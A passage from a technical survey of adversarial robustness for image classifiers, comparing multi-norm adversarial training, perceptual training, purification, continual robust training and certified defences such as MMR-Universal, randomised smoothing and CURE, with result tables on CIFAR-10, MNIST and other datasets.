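Hsiung and colleagues also compared the RobustBench ranking of the top ten l_infinity models with their ranking under composite attacks. The rank correlation was 0.16 for semantic attacks and 0.38 for full ones, and they conclude that testing only in l_p balls is biased and incomplete. That may be true, but ten models are too few to show it by rank correlation, since a value of 0.38 is compatible with both no relation and a strong positive one. The large drops in accuracy in the table are better evidence.

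The semantic attack is also limited because each transformation has one setting for the whole image, so the attacker controls only five numbers and the order of the transformations. A model with 70.3% accuracy here may do much worse against StAdv and ReColor, which Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues consider stronger. The 70.3% may also be too high even for these five transformations, because the attack uses gradients to search for the rotation angle, and Engstrom and colleagues had found that gradients do not reliably locate the worst rotation. Still, these weak transformations reduced two of the strongest l_infinity networks to about 20% accuracy, and camera filters or aperture changes could produce some of them without any attacker.

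### How joint l_p training transfers to other attacks

Training against several l_p norms might also give some resistance to attacks outside them. Croce and Hein tested this in 2022 with eight attacks that were not used to train their CIFAR-10 networks. Three of these change only part of the image: a limited number of pixels (l_0 attack), a small region (patch attack) or the border (frame attack). The other five add fog, snow, striped Gabor noise, elastic distortion or JPEG artefacts, each optimised to cause errors. Croce and Hein also measured accuracy on common corruptions.

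Jiang and Singh ran a similar test in 2024, without the patches and frames. Both tests used a WideResNet-28-10 for every model except the perceptually trained one, which is a ResNet-50. The table gives percentages, and the union columns show the share of images classified correctly under every unseen attack.

| Training | Corruptions, 2022 | Union of eight, 2022 | Corruptions, 2024 | Union of six, 2024 |
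|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6 | 0.0 | – | – |
| l_infinity | 72.6 | 2.0 | 73.4 | 19.1 |
| l_2 | 79.2 | 4.5 | 77.2 | 16.2 |
| l_1 | 75.0 | 8.6 | 78.2 | 12.8 |
| Perceptual | 76.9 | 8.0 | – | – |
| AVG | 73.6 | 10.9 | – | – |
| MSD | 71.7 | 12.9 | – | – |
| SAT | 72.0 | 13.8 | – | – |
| MAX | 71.3 | 15.3 | 71.0 | 24.4 |
| E-AT | 71.3 | 15.9 | 71.5 | 21.9 |
| RAMP | – | – | 75.5 | 26.1 |

In both tests, every network trained on several norms beats every network trained on one. In the 2022 test, MAX and E-AT had almost twice the union accuracy of the best single-norm network, though they still misclassified about 84% of images under at least one of the eight attacks.

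The single-norm networks fail because each is very weak against one or two kinds of attack. The l_infinity network had only 7.3% accuracy against l_0 attacks and 5.1% against JPEG attacks. The l_1 network had 40.9% and 25.5% against these, but only 20.6% against snow. E-AT had at least 30% against all eight attacks. Its result against l_0 attacks is less surprising, because an l_0 attack makes the same kind of concentrated change as an l_1 attack. Its gain against JPEG attacks, to 38.7%, is a clearer example of robustness extending to a new kind of change.

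The union accuracies from the two years are not comparable. E-AT had similar accuracy against fog, snow, Gabor noise and elastic distortion in both tests, but its l_0 accuracy rose from 39.5% in 2022 to 58.5% in 2024, and its JPEG accuracy from 38.7% to 60.3%. The l_infinity network's l_0 accuracy rose from 7.3% to 55.5%. Weaker settings for the l_0 and JPEG attacks in 2024 would explain this pattern and joint training's smaller lead that year. The ranking of MAX and E-AT reversed between the tests, so neither has a dependable advantage.

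Joint training does not help with common corruptions. In 2022, E-AT had 71.3% accuracy on them, about the same as the ordinary network's 71.6% and well below the l_2 network's 79.2%. Most of that gap was already present on clean images, where the l_2 network had 87.8% accuracy and E-AT had 79.1%. Corruption lowered the accuracy of both by about eight points and that of the ordinary network by 23. In 2024, RAMP had 75.5% accuracy on corrupted images, better than E-AT but still below the l_1 and l_2 networks.

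A network that resists natural corruptions may not resist attacks either. Jiang and Singh tested one built for such corruptions, and it had 91.1% accuracy on them. Its union accuracy over the six attacks was 0.0%, because the JPEG attack succeeded on every image.

### Training on perceptual distance

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more direct approach in 2021. Their perceptual adversarial training replaces the l_p ball with all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original, in the hope that this one set covers most changes a person would barely notice. Instead of projecting onto this set, the attack can use a penalty:

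$$\max_{x'}\ L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')-\epsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero while the changed image stays within distance ε and grows beyond that. The rest of the training loop is standard.

According to Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), whose position paper reviews this work, the resulting networks resisted l_p, spatial and colour attacks without training on any of them. The version that did best on unseen CIFAR-10 attacks had only 71.6% clean accuracy, however. (The position paper prints "robust accuracy", but the passage is about losses on clean images.)

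The 2022 re-evaluation was less favourable to the perceptually trained network. Its clean accuracy was 82.6%, and its 53.5% accuracy against adversarial fog was the best of all ten networks. However, it reached only 13.7% against JPEG attacks, and its union accuracy of 8.0% was about half that of E-AT. Patches, frames and heavy weather are plainly visible, so training against barely noticeable changes was unlikely to protect against them. That explanation fits the JPEG result less well. Ghazanfari and colleagues later identified weaknesses in LPIPS itself and trained with a modified distance, R-LPIPS.

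### Rejecting doubtful images

A classifier that can decline to answer does not need to recover the right label from every attacked image. David Stutz and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 as confidence-calibrated adversarial training. They train on l_infinity attacks, but the target probabilities change with the size of the perturbation:

$$\text{target}=\lambda\,e_y+(1-\lambda)\,\tfrac1K\mathbf 1,\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

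Here e_y puts all the probability on the correct class, K is the number of classes, and ρ sets how fast confidence should fade. With ten classes and ρ = 1, the target for the correct class is 100% on a clean image, 55% halfway to the edge of the ball and 10% at the edge. After training, the system rejects any image for which the network's confidence is below a threshold. Training is meant to keep confidence low beyond the ball and in other norms. Stutz and colleagues reported that it does, with better results against larger l_infinity attacks, l_0, l_1 and l_2 attacks, and frames.

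Croce and Hein regard the method as effective but hard to compare with adversarial training, since the network is not robust if it cannot reject inputs. If a rejected attack counts as a success for the defender, a system that rejects everything is perfectly robust, so the figures mean little without the share of clean images rejected. A rejection is harmless where a person can check the image, but in a moving car, an attacker who can force rejections at will has already done damage. A fair test also needs an attack optimized for a wrong answer with high confidence, because an attack that stops at the first wrong label will often produce images that the confidence threshold rejects.

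### Purifying images with diffusion models

Purification changes the image before it reaches the classifier. A diffusion model is a generative network trained to turn noisy images back into natural ones step by step. In DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, the defender first adds a chosen amount of random noise to the input, enough to mask a small perturbation but not the object. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Training uses no attacks, so in principle the method favours no family of perturbations.

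Nie and colleagues reported about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against l_infinity attacks at 8/255, and better results than adversarial training against unseen attacks. But the denoising takes many random steps, so computing accurate gradients takes a lot of computation, and an attack that uses poor gradients makes the defence look more robust than it is. In 2023, Mintong Kang and colleagues built an attack designed for these defences and reported that it lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points compared with earlier attacks.

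Even with accurate tests, purification should work better against some families of perturbation than others. The noise it adds can hide a faint l_infinity perturbation, but a slightly rotated or recoloured photograph still looks natural, so the diffusion model is unlikely to restore the original.

### Keeping the outputs close together

Variation regularisation, which Sihui Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps ordinary adversarial training on a known attack and adds a penalty. For each training image x, it looks for the two perturbed versions whose outputs differ most:

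$$V(x)=\max_{u,v\,\in\,C(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2$$

C(x) is the set of allowed perturbed versions of the image x, and h gives the network's outputs. The penalty is the average of V(x) over the training images. Ordinary adversarial training only has to keep the correct class ahead. The penalty also discourages large changes in the outputs that do not change the label, since a different attack might push the outputs further in the same direction.

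Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested the penalty again on a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10. They trained against attacks in one norm and tested against twelve kinds of attack, including the one used in training. They also tried penalizing how far uniform random noise moves the outputs, which takes less compute. The accuracies are percentages.

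| Training attack | Penalty | Clean | Same attack | StAdv | ReColor | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 | None | 91.1 | 70.0 | 0.8 | 33.7 | 0.1 |
| l_2 | Variation | 90.0 | 70.4 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| l_2 | Uniform noise | 88.3 | 66.7 | 26.2 | 60.2 | 6.2 |
| l_infinity | None | 85.5 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 1.3 |
| l_infinity | Variation | 82.6 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 62.1 | 5.1 |
| l_infinity | Uniform noise | 78.0 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 8.4 |

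Variation regularisation raises accuracy against StAdv by about 13 points without lowering accuracy against the training attack. The noise penalty raises it more, but with l_infinity training it lowers accuracy against l_infinity by 10 points and clean accuracy by 7.5. These penalties improve accuracy against an unseen attack, but no network in the comparison reached 10% union accuracy, so they do not make a model secure.

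### Updating a deployed model

If no model resists attacks left out of its training, the defender has to keep updating the deployed model. Dai, Xiang and colleagues proposed studying this problem as continual adaptive robustness. The defender may learn of a new attack when researchers publish it, when the defender's security team finds it, or when someone uses it. If producing an updated model takes time t_A, attackers can exploit the old one for at least that long. A slow method may therefore protect less than a quick one, even if its final accuracy is higher.

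Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues turned this into a precise requirement with two limits on the loss over all known attacks. The loss may rise to the higher limit during a grace period after a new attack appears, but must then return to the lower one. The defender therefore needs a model that has some resistance to the new attack before it is updated, can be updated quickly, and loses little robustness to earlier attacks.

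Their method, continual robust training, starts with 100 epochs of adversarial training on one attack and adds 10 epochs of fine-tuning whenever a new attack appears. In both stages they penalise the average of A(x), the largest distance between the outputs for the clean image and for any perturbed version:

$$A(x)=\max_{u\,\in\,C(x)}\|h(u)-h(x)\|_2$$

A(x) is between V(x)/2 and V(x), because the clean image belongs to the allowed set and the distance between any two perturbed outputs is at most twice the maximum distance from the clean output. A single attack step approximates this maximum.

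The theoretical motivation is a bound on the gap between the losses L_1 and L_2 under two attacks:

$$L_1-L_2\ \le\ M_1\big(\bar A_1+\bar A_2\big)+D$$

Ā_1 and Ā_2 are the averages of A(x) for the two attacks over a sample of images, M_1 limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs, and D is a sampling term that shrinks as the sample grows. The bound holds because attack 1 can raise the loss above its clean value by at most M_1 times the distance it moves the outputs, and attack 2 can lower the loss below its clean value by at most M_1 times the distance that attack moves them. But during initial training, the penalty controls only the distance for the known attack. The bound does not keep the distance for an unseen attack small, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

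In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the model trained first on l_2 attacks, and then StAdv, l_infinity and ReColor became known one at a time, in that order. The table gives union accuracy, in percent, over the attacks known at each stage. "One attack per batch" is the E-AT sampling rule applied to all known attacks.

| Fine-tuning | After StAdv | After l_infinity | After ReColor | Hours for last update |
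|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 41.1 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 3.11 |
| New attack only, with penalty | 55.0 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 4.24 |
| One attack per batch | 48.1 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 2.34 |
| One attack per batch, with penalty | 55.8 | 35.7 | 34.9 | 3.35 |
| MAX | 51.3 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 8.45 |

A classifier fine-tuned only on the newest attack quickly loses its robustness to earlier ones. When the l_infinity attack was introduced, accuracy against StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2% without the penalty and from 61.5% to 47.3% with it. Continuing to train on old attacks also helps, and combining this with the penalty ends 5.5 points above the same sampling rule without it.

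The penalty also helps before the first update. When StAdv appeared, the l_2 network trained without the penalty had 2.1% accuracy against it, while the one trained with the penalty had 48.2%. The penalty increased initial training time from 8.7 to 17.2 hours and lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 89.4%. The benefit depends heavily on the penalty's strength. In a separate experiment, half the weight gave only 17.4% accuracy against StAdv. The StAdv and ReColor figures are less certain than the l_p figures because they come from 20-step gradient-based attacks rather than the full AutoAttack.

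An update can also make a model worse. The network fine-tuned on one attack per batch with the penalty already had 72.2% accuracy against ReColor before that attack was introduced. The last update barely changed this, and union accuracy over all four attacks fell from 35.5% to 34.9%. Fine-tuning on ReColor alone, even with the penalty, lowered union accuracy from 36.6% to 19.2%. A defender should therefore test the current model against a new attack before deciding whether to train on it.

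Dai and colleagues compare their method with training from scratch on all four attacks at once. MAX reached 37.4% union accuracy in 61.1 hours, and drawing one attack at random per batch reached 30.8% in 13.2 hours. Their method reached 34.9% in 26.9 hours over all stages, with a higher average robust accuracy than either (58.9%, compared with 54.2% for MAX). Fine-tuning with MAX at each stage, without the penalty, reached 36.0% in 26.8 hours. The total time was about the same, but with the penalty the last update took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5, which matters if attackers are already using the new attack.

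On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they also fine-tuned with and without the penalty on 144 pairs of an initial and a new attack. The penalty raised union accuracy for most pairs, by as much as 8.7 points. Penalising random noise during fine-tuning lowered union accuracy for many pairs, although the same noise had helped in initial training. On ImageNette and CIFAR-100, retraining from scratch on all the attacks still gave better results than continual training, so it may be the better choice for a defender with enough time between attacks.

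## Provable guarantees for several norms

All the robust accuracies given so far are upper limits on the true values. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a given set changes the classifier's label for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the defender has such a proof. For a union of families, each image needs a proof for every family. The true robust accuracy lies between the two measurements:

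$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{tested accuracy}$$

An image without a certificate may still be safe, because a verifier (the program that searches for the proof) usually has to overestimate what the attacker can do. Interval bound propagation, the simplest example, takes the range of each input value, computes the range of each unit layer by layer, and certifies the image if the lowest score in the correct class's range exceeds the highest score in every other class's range.

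Suppose the attacker can move x_1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x_2 between 0.1 and 0.3. The correct class scores 2x_1 − x_2, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.1, and another class scores x_1, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The ranges overlap, so the method finds no proof. But the correct class always leads by x_1 − x_2, which is at least 0.1. The method misses this because it combines a low x_1 in one score with a high x_1 in the other.

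### Converting a certificate to another norm

A certificate in one norm implies weaker ones in the others. For p < q and an image with d values,

$$\|\delta\|_q\ \le\ \|\delta\|_p\ \le\ d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,\|\delta\|_q$$

On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, a certificate for an l_2 radius of 0.5 also covers an l_1 radius of 0.5, because a perturbation's l_2 size is never larger than its l_1 size. It covers no larger l_1 radius, because an attacker can put the whole change on one input value. An l_infinity perturbation of size s can have an l_2 size as large as s√3072, or about 55.4s, so the certificate covers an l_infinity radius of only 0.5/55.4, or about 0.009.

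The table converts a certificate at each of the usual radii.

| Certificate | l_infinity radius | l_2 radius | l_1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| l_2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l_1, 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.217 | 12 |

No certificate for one norm reaches the usual radius in another. The l_2 certificate implies an l_infinity radius that is 3.5 times too small and an l_1 radius that is 24 times too small. To cover both of the other balls, a defender would need an l_2 radius of about 3.46, almost seven times the usual one. A change that moves twelve values through their full range has this l_2 size.

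Converting an l_2 guarantee to an l_infinity guarantee loses more as the image gets larger. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, an l_2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l_infinity radius of about a third of one brightness level. The converted radius can be too small even for small inputs. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the attacker controls fewer than 30 features, and an l_2 certificate of 0.05 converts to an l_infinity radius of only 0.010 to 0.013, well below the 0.05 that the attacks use.

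### Enlarging the linear regions

At the usual radii, certificates in both l_1 and l_infinity guarantee an l_2 radius of only 0.218. If the network is linear throughout both balls, the guaranteed radius rises to 0.614. Croce and Hein therefore designed MMR-Universal, a regulariser that trains a ReLU network to have large linear regions around its training images.

Because the network is linear inside each region, the region's borders and the boundaries between classes are flat there. The l_p distance from an image x to a flat boundary ⟨v, z⟩ + a = 0 is

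$$d_p(x)=\frac{|\langle v,x\rangle+a|}{\|v\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For v = (3, 1) and a numerator of 2, the l_1 distance is 2/3 ≈ 0.67 and the l_infinity distance is 2/4 = 0.5.

Let ρ_1 be the l_1 distance from a correctly classified image to the nearest boundary of either kind, and ρ_∞ the corresponding l_infinity distance. The l_1 ball of radius ρ_1 and the l_infinity ball of radius ρ_∞ then both lie inside the region and on the correct side of every class boundary, and so does their convex hull. This certifies the image in every norm between l_1 and l_infinity, up to a radius of at least

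$$\rho_1^{1/p}\,\rho_\infty^{\,1-1/p}$$

For l_2 this is √(ρ_1ρ_∞), the same bound as for a linear classifier.

During training, MMR-Universal adds a penalty for each nearby boundary:

$$\lambda_1\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_1}{\gamma_1}\Big)+\lambda_\infty\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_\infty}{\gamma_\infty}\Big)$$

The loss includes two averages of this penalty, one over the nearest region borders and one over all the class boundaries. With γ_1 = 2, a boundary at an l_1 distance of 0.5 adds 0.75λ_1, and one at a distance of 2 or more adds nothing. If the network misclassifies the image, the distance to the class boundary counts as negative, which raises the penalty. The number of region borders in the average starts at 20% of the network's hidden units and falls to 5%. Pushing away many borders at once enlarges the regions faster than pushing away only the nearest one.

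To certify the trained networks, Croce and Hein used two existing verifiers, which can find proofs that extend beyond a single linear region. One solves the verification problem exactly but is fast enough only for l_infinity. The other works for all three norms but gives looser bounds. Both benefit from the regulariser because they work best when few ReLU units can switch on or off within the ball.

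### Certified and tested accuracy on the same networks

Croce and Hein also attacked the networks at the radii they used for certification, so their results bound the true union accuracy from above and below. The table compares MMR-Universal with MAX training on the same small network with two convolutional layers. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and the third dataset German traffic signs. Accuracies are percentages, and the union figures come from 1,000 images.

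| Dataset | Radii (l_1, l_2, l_infinity) | Training | Clean | Tested union | Certified union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | MAX | 99.2 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | MMR-Universal | 97.0 | 87.6 | 79.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | MAX | 85.9 | 70.4 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | MMR-Universal | 81.4 | 56.5 | 47.1 |
| Traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | MAX | 91.2 | 54.8 | 0.0 |
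| Traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | MMR-Universal | 84.0 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | MAX | 64.6 | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | MMR-Universal | 53.0 | 36.2 | 35.4 |

The zeros for MAX mean only that the verifiers found no proof for any image, so its true union accuracy on MNIST could be anywhere from 0% to 95.1%. For the MMR-Universal network on CIFAR-10, the true union accuracy lies between 35.4% and 36.2%. On the traffic signs, the certified 47.6% exceeds even the tested accuracy of the nine other networks in the comparison, apart from MAX, so a stronger attack cannot remove that advantage.

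MMR-Universal provides a certificate, but its tested union accuracy is 6 to 14 points lower than MAX's on every dataset, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 11.6 points lower. The l_1, l_2 and l_infinity radii for CIFAR-10 are also only a sixth, a fifth and a quarter of the usual ones, respectively.

On MNIST, the 8.4-point gap between tested and certified accuracy comes from l_1. In l_infinity, the exact verifier certifies the same accuracy that the classifier has under attack. The l_1 verifier is looser and certifies only 79.2% accuracy, compared with 93.6% under attack. Better l_1 verification might therefore raise the certified accuracy without any new training.

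Certificates also transfer poorly between norms, even where tested robustness transfers well. A CIFAR-10 network trained for certified l_infinity robustness had 52.0% certified accuracy in that norm. In l_1, its tested accuracy was 48.1% but its certified accuracy was 0.0%. Apart from MMR-Universal, the best certified union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.0%.

### Randomised smoothing

The exact verifiers are too slow for large networks. Randomised smoothing works on a network of any size because it uses only the network's predictions. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the labels.

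The size of the certificate depends on the noise. If the winning label has a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the radii are

$$r_2=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\ \ \text{(Gaussian noise)},\qquad r_1=2\lambda\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\ \ \text{(uniform noise)}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the uniform noise ranges from −λ to λ. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the l_2 radius is 0.64. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation has λ = 0.87 and gives an l_1 radius of 0.69. The vote shares are estimated from a sample, so the guarantee is probabilistic. A common choice is 100,000 noisy copies per image, with an allowed 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

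Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, show how strongly the noise favours one norm. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian smoothing with 76.4% clean accuracy had an average certified l_1 radius of 0.430, while uniform smoothing with 75.2% clean accuracy reached 0.967. (Misclassified images count as zero in these averages.)

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that, for p above 2, no choice of noise lets a method that uses only the vote shares certify useful accuracy beyond a radius proportional to d^(1/p − 1/2). For l_infinity this is 1/√d, the same factor that made the converted l_2 certificate so small. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the gradient of the smoothed classifier as well as the vote shares to compute radii in l_1, l_2 and l_infinity from one Gaussian-smoothed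 network. Its l_2 radius is never smaller than the standard one. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) adds different amounts of noise to different input values, and reports higher certified accuracy in all three norms than with equal noise.

Nandi and colleagues cover two norms by smoothing the same network twice, with a different kind of noise each time. If both versions return the same label, the system takes the larger certified radius in each norm; otherwise, it abstains. At about 60% clean accuracy, this gave average radii of 0.783 for l_1 and 0.742 for l_2, compared with 0.734 in both norms for the best Gaussian baseline.

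The larger radius is a weaker guarantee than it looks, because only one of the two versions is certain to keep its label up to that distance. If the other changes its answer, the system abstains. The average l_1 radius is also far below 12, and Nandi and colleagues report no l_infinity results or union accuracy.

### Certified training for several norms since 2024

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, adapt the ideas behind MAX and RAMP to certified training. They describe their framework, CURE, as the first for several norms, although MMR-Universal came about five years earlier. Each training batch has four steps:

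1. Run an l_infinity attack and an l_2 attack on every image.
2. Put a small box around each attacked image, and use interval bounds to find the lowest score of the correct class and the highest scores of the others.
3. Compute the loss from these bounds for each attack, and keep the larger one.
4. On images that the bounds already prove correct in one norm, penalise differences between the bounds for the two norms.

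The fourth step, called bound alignment, is RAMP's divergence term with bounds in place of probabilities. Like RAMP, CURE also mixes in part of the ordinary training updates. CURE uses no l_1 attacks because, according to Jiang and colleagues, l_1 bounds are looser and the verification tools are less mature.

The small boxes cover only part of each ball, so training alone does not prove that the network is robust throughout it. A separate verifier, α,β-CROWN, certifies the trained network in all three norms. It computes tighter bounds than interval arithmetic does, and it splits the problem into smaller cases when those bounds are still too loose.

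The table compares CURE, trained from scratch, with certified training for l_infinity alone. Both use a seven-layer convolutional network. The union figures are certified accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Radii (l_1, l_2, l_infinity) | l_infinity only: clean | l_infinity only: union | CURE: clean | CURE: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 99.2 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| MNIST | 2, 1, 0.3 | 98.7 | 38.5 | 98.0 | 70.5 |
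| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 79.2 | 60.3 | 76.0 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1, 0.5, 8/255 | 51.8 | 3.5 | 49.5 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 39.7 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 30.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 72/255, 36/255, 1/255 | 28.3 | 12.9 | 29.7 | 22.4 |

(The abstract's figures of 32.0%, 25.8% and 10.6% are the largest gains in percentage points on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, not accuracies.)

CURE's advantage depends on the radii. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, l_infinity is the limiting norm for both networks, and the 0.9-point gain could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 images. At the larger radii, the l_infinity network has 36.3% certified accuracy in its own norm but 6.0% in l_2 and 3.8% in l_1. CURE scores 2.1 points lower in l_infinity but reaches 28.1% in l_2 and 32.0% in l_1. The TinyImageNet figures are less certain because they come from only 170 images.

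Most of the improvement over a plain MAX loss comes from bound alignment. At the larger CIFAR-10 radii, alignment raised certified union accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6%, and the ordinary updates added another 2.7 points. Fine-tuning an l_infinity network for a fifth of the usual epochs reached 29.3%, higher than training from scratch, but clean accuracy fell to 40.2%.

Jiang and colleagues also certified CIFAR-10 networks against three combinations of rotation, shear, scaling, contrast and brightness changes, which lie outside the l_p balls. Average certified accuracy was 28.1% with l_infinity training, 32.9% with CURE, and 34.9% with a simpler variant that adds the l_2 and l_infinity losses. Conversely, networks with certified training for these geometric changes reached at most 21.5% certified union accuracy over the three norms, compared with 61.2% for CURE at the same radii.

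### Comparisons at equal radii

On MNIST, CURE's smaller radii match those of Croce and Hein for l_1 and l_infinity and are larger for l_2, so its guarantee of 97.5% covers a larger set of perturbations than MMR-Universal's guarantee of 79.2%. CURE's figure also exceeds the 95.1% that MAX reached under attack on the smaller set. CURE used a deeper network, which may explain part of the difference, but on MNIST at these radii a guarantee no longer requires giving up much accuracy.

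On CIFAR-10, the larger setting uses the usual l_infinity and l_2 radii, so CURE can be compared in each norm with the E-AT network trained from scratch. CURE's certified accuracy is 34.2% in l_infinity and 28.1% in l_2, while E-AT's tested accuracy is 43.0% and 66.4%. Clean accuracy is 49.5% for CURE and 81.9% for E-AT.

The union accuracies are not comparable, because CURE's l_1 radius is 1 instead of 12. Raising it to 12 could only lower CURE's union accuracy of 26.3%. Neither Croce and Hein nor Jiang and colleagues certifies a network at all three usual radii. Jiang and colleagues also report no union accuracy under attack for their image classifiers, so it is unclear how much of CURE's shortfall comes from loose bounds and how much from images that an attacker could get misclassified.
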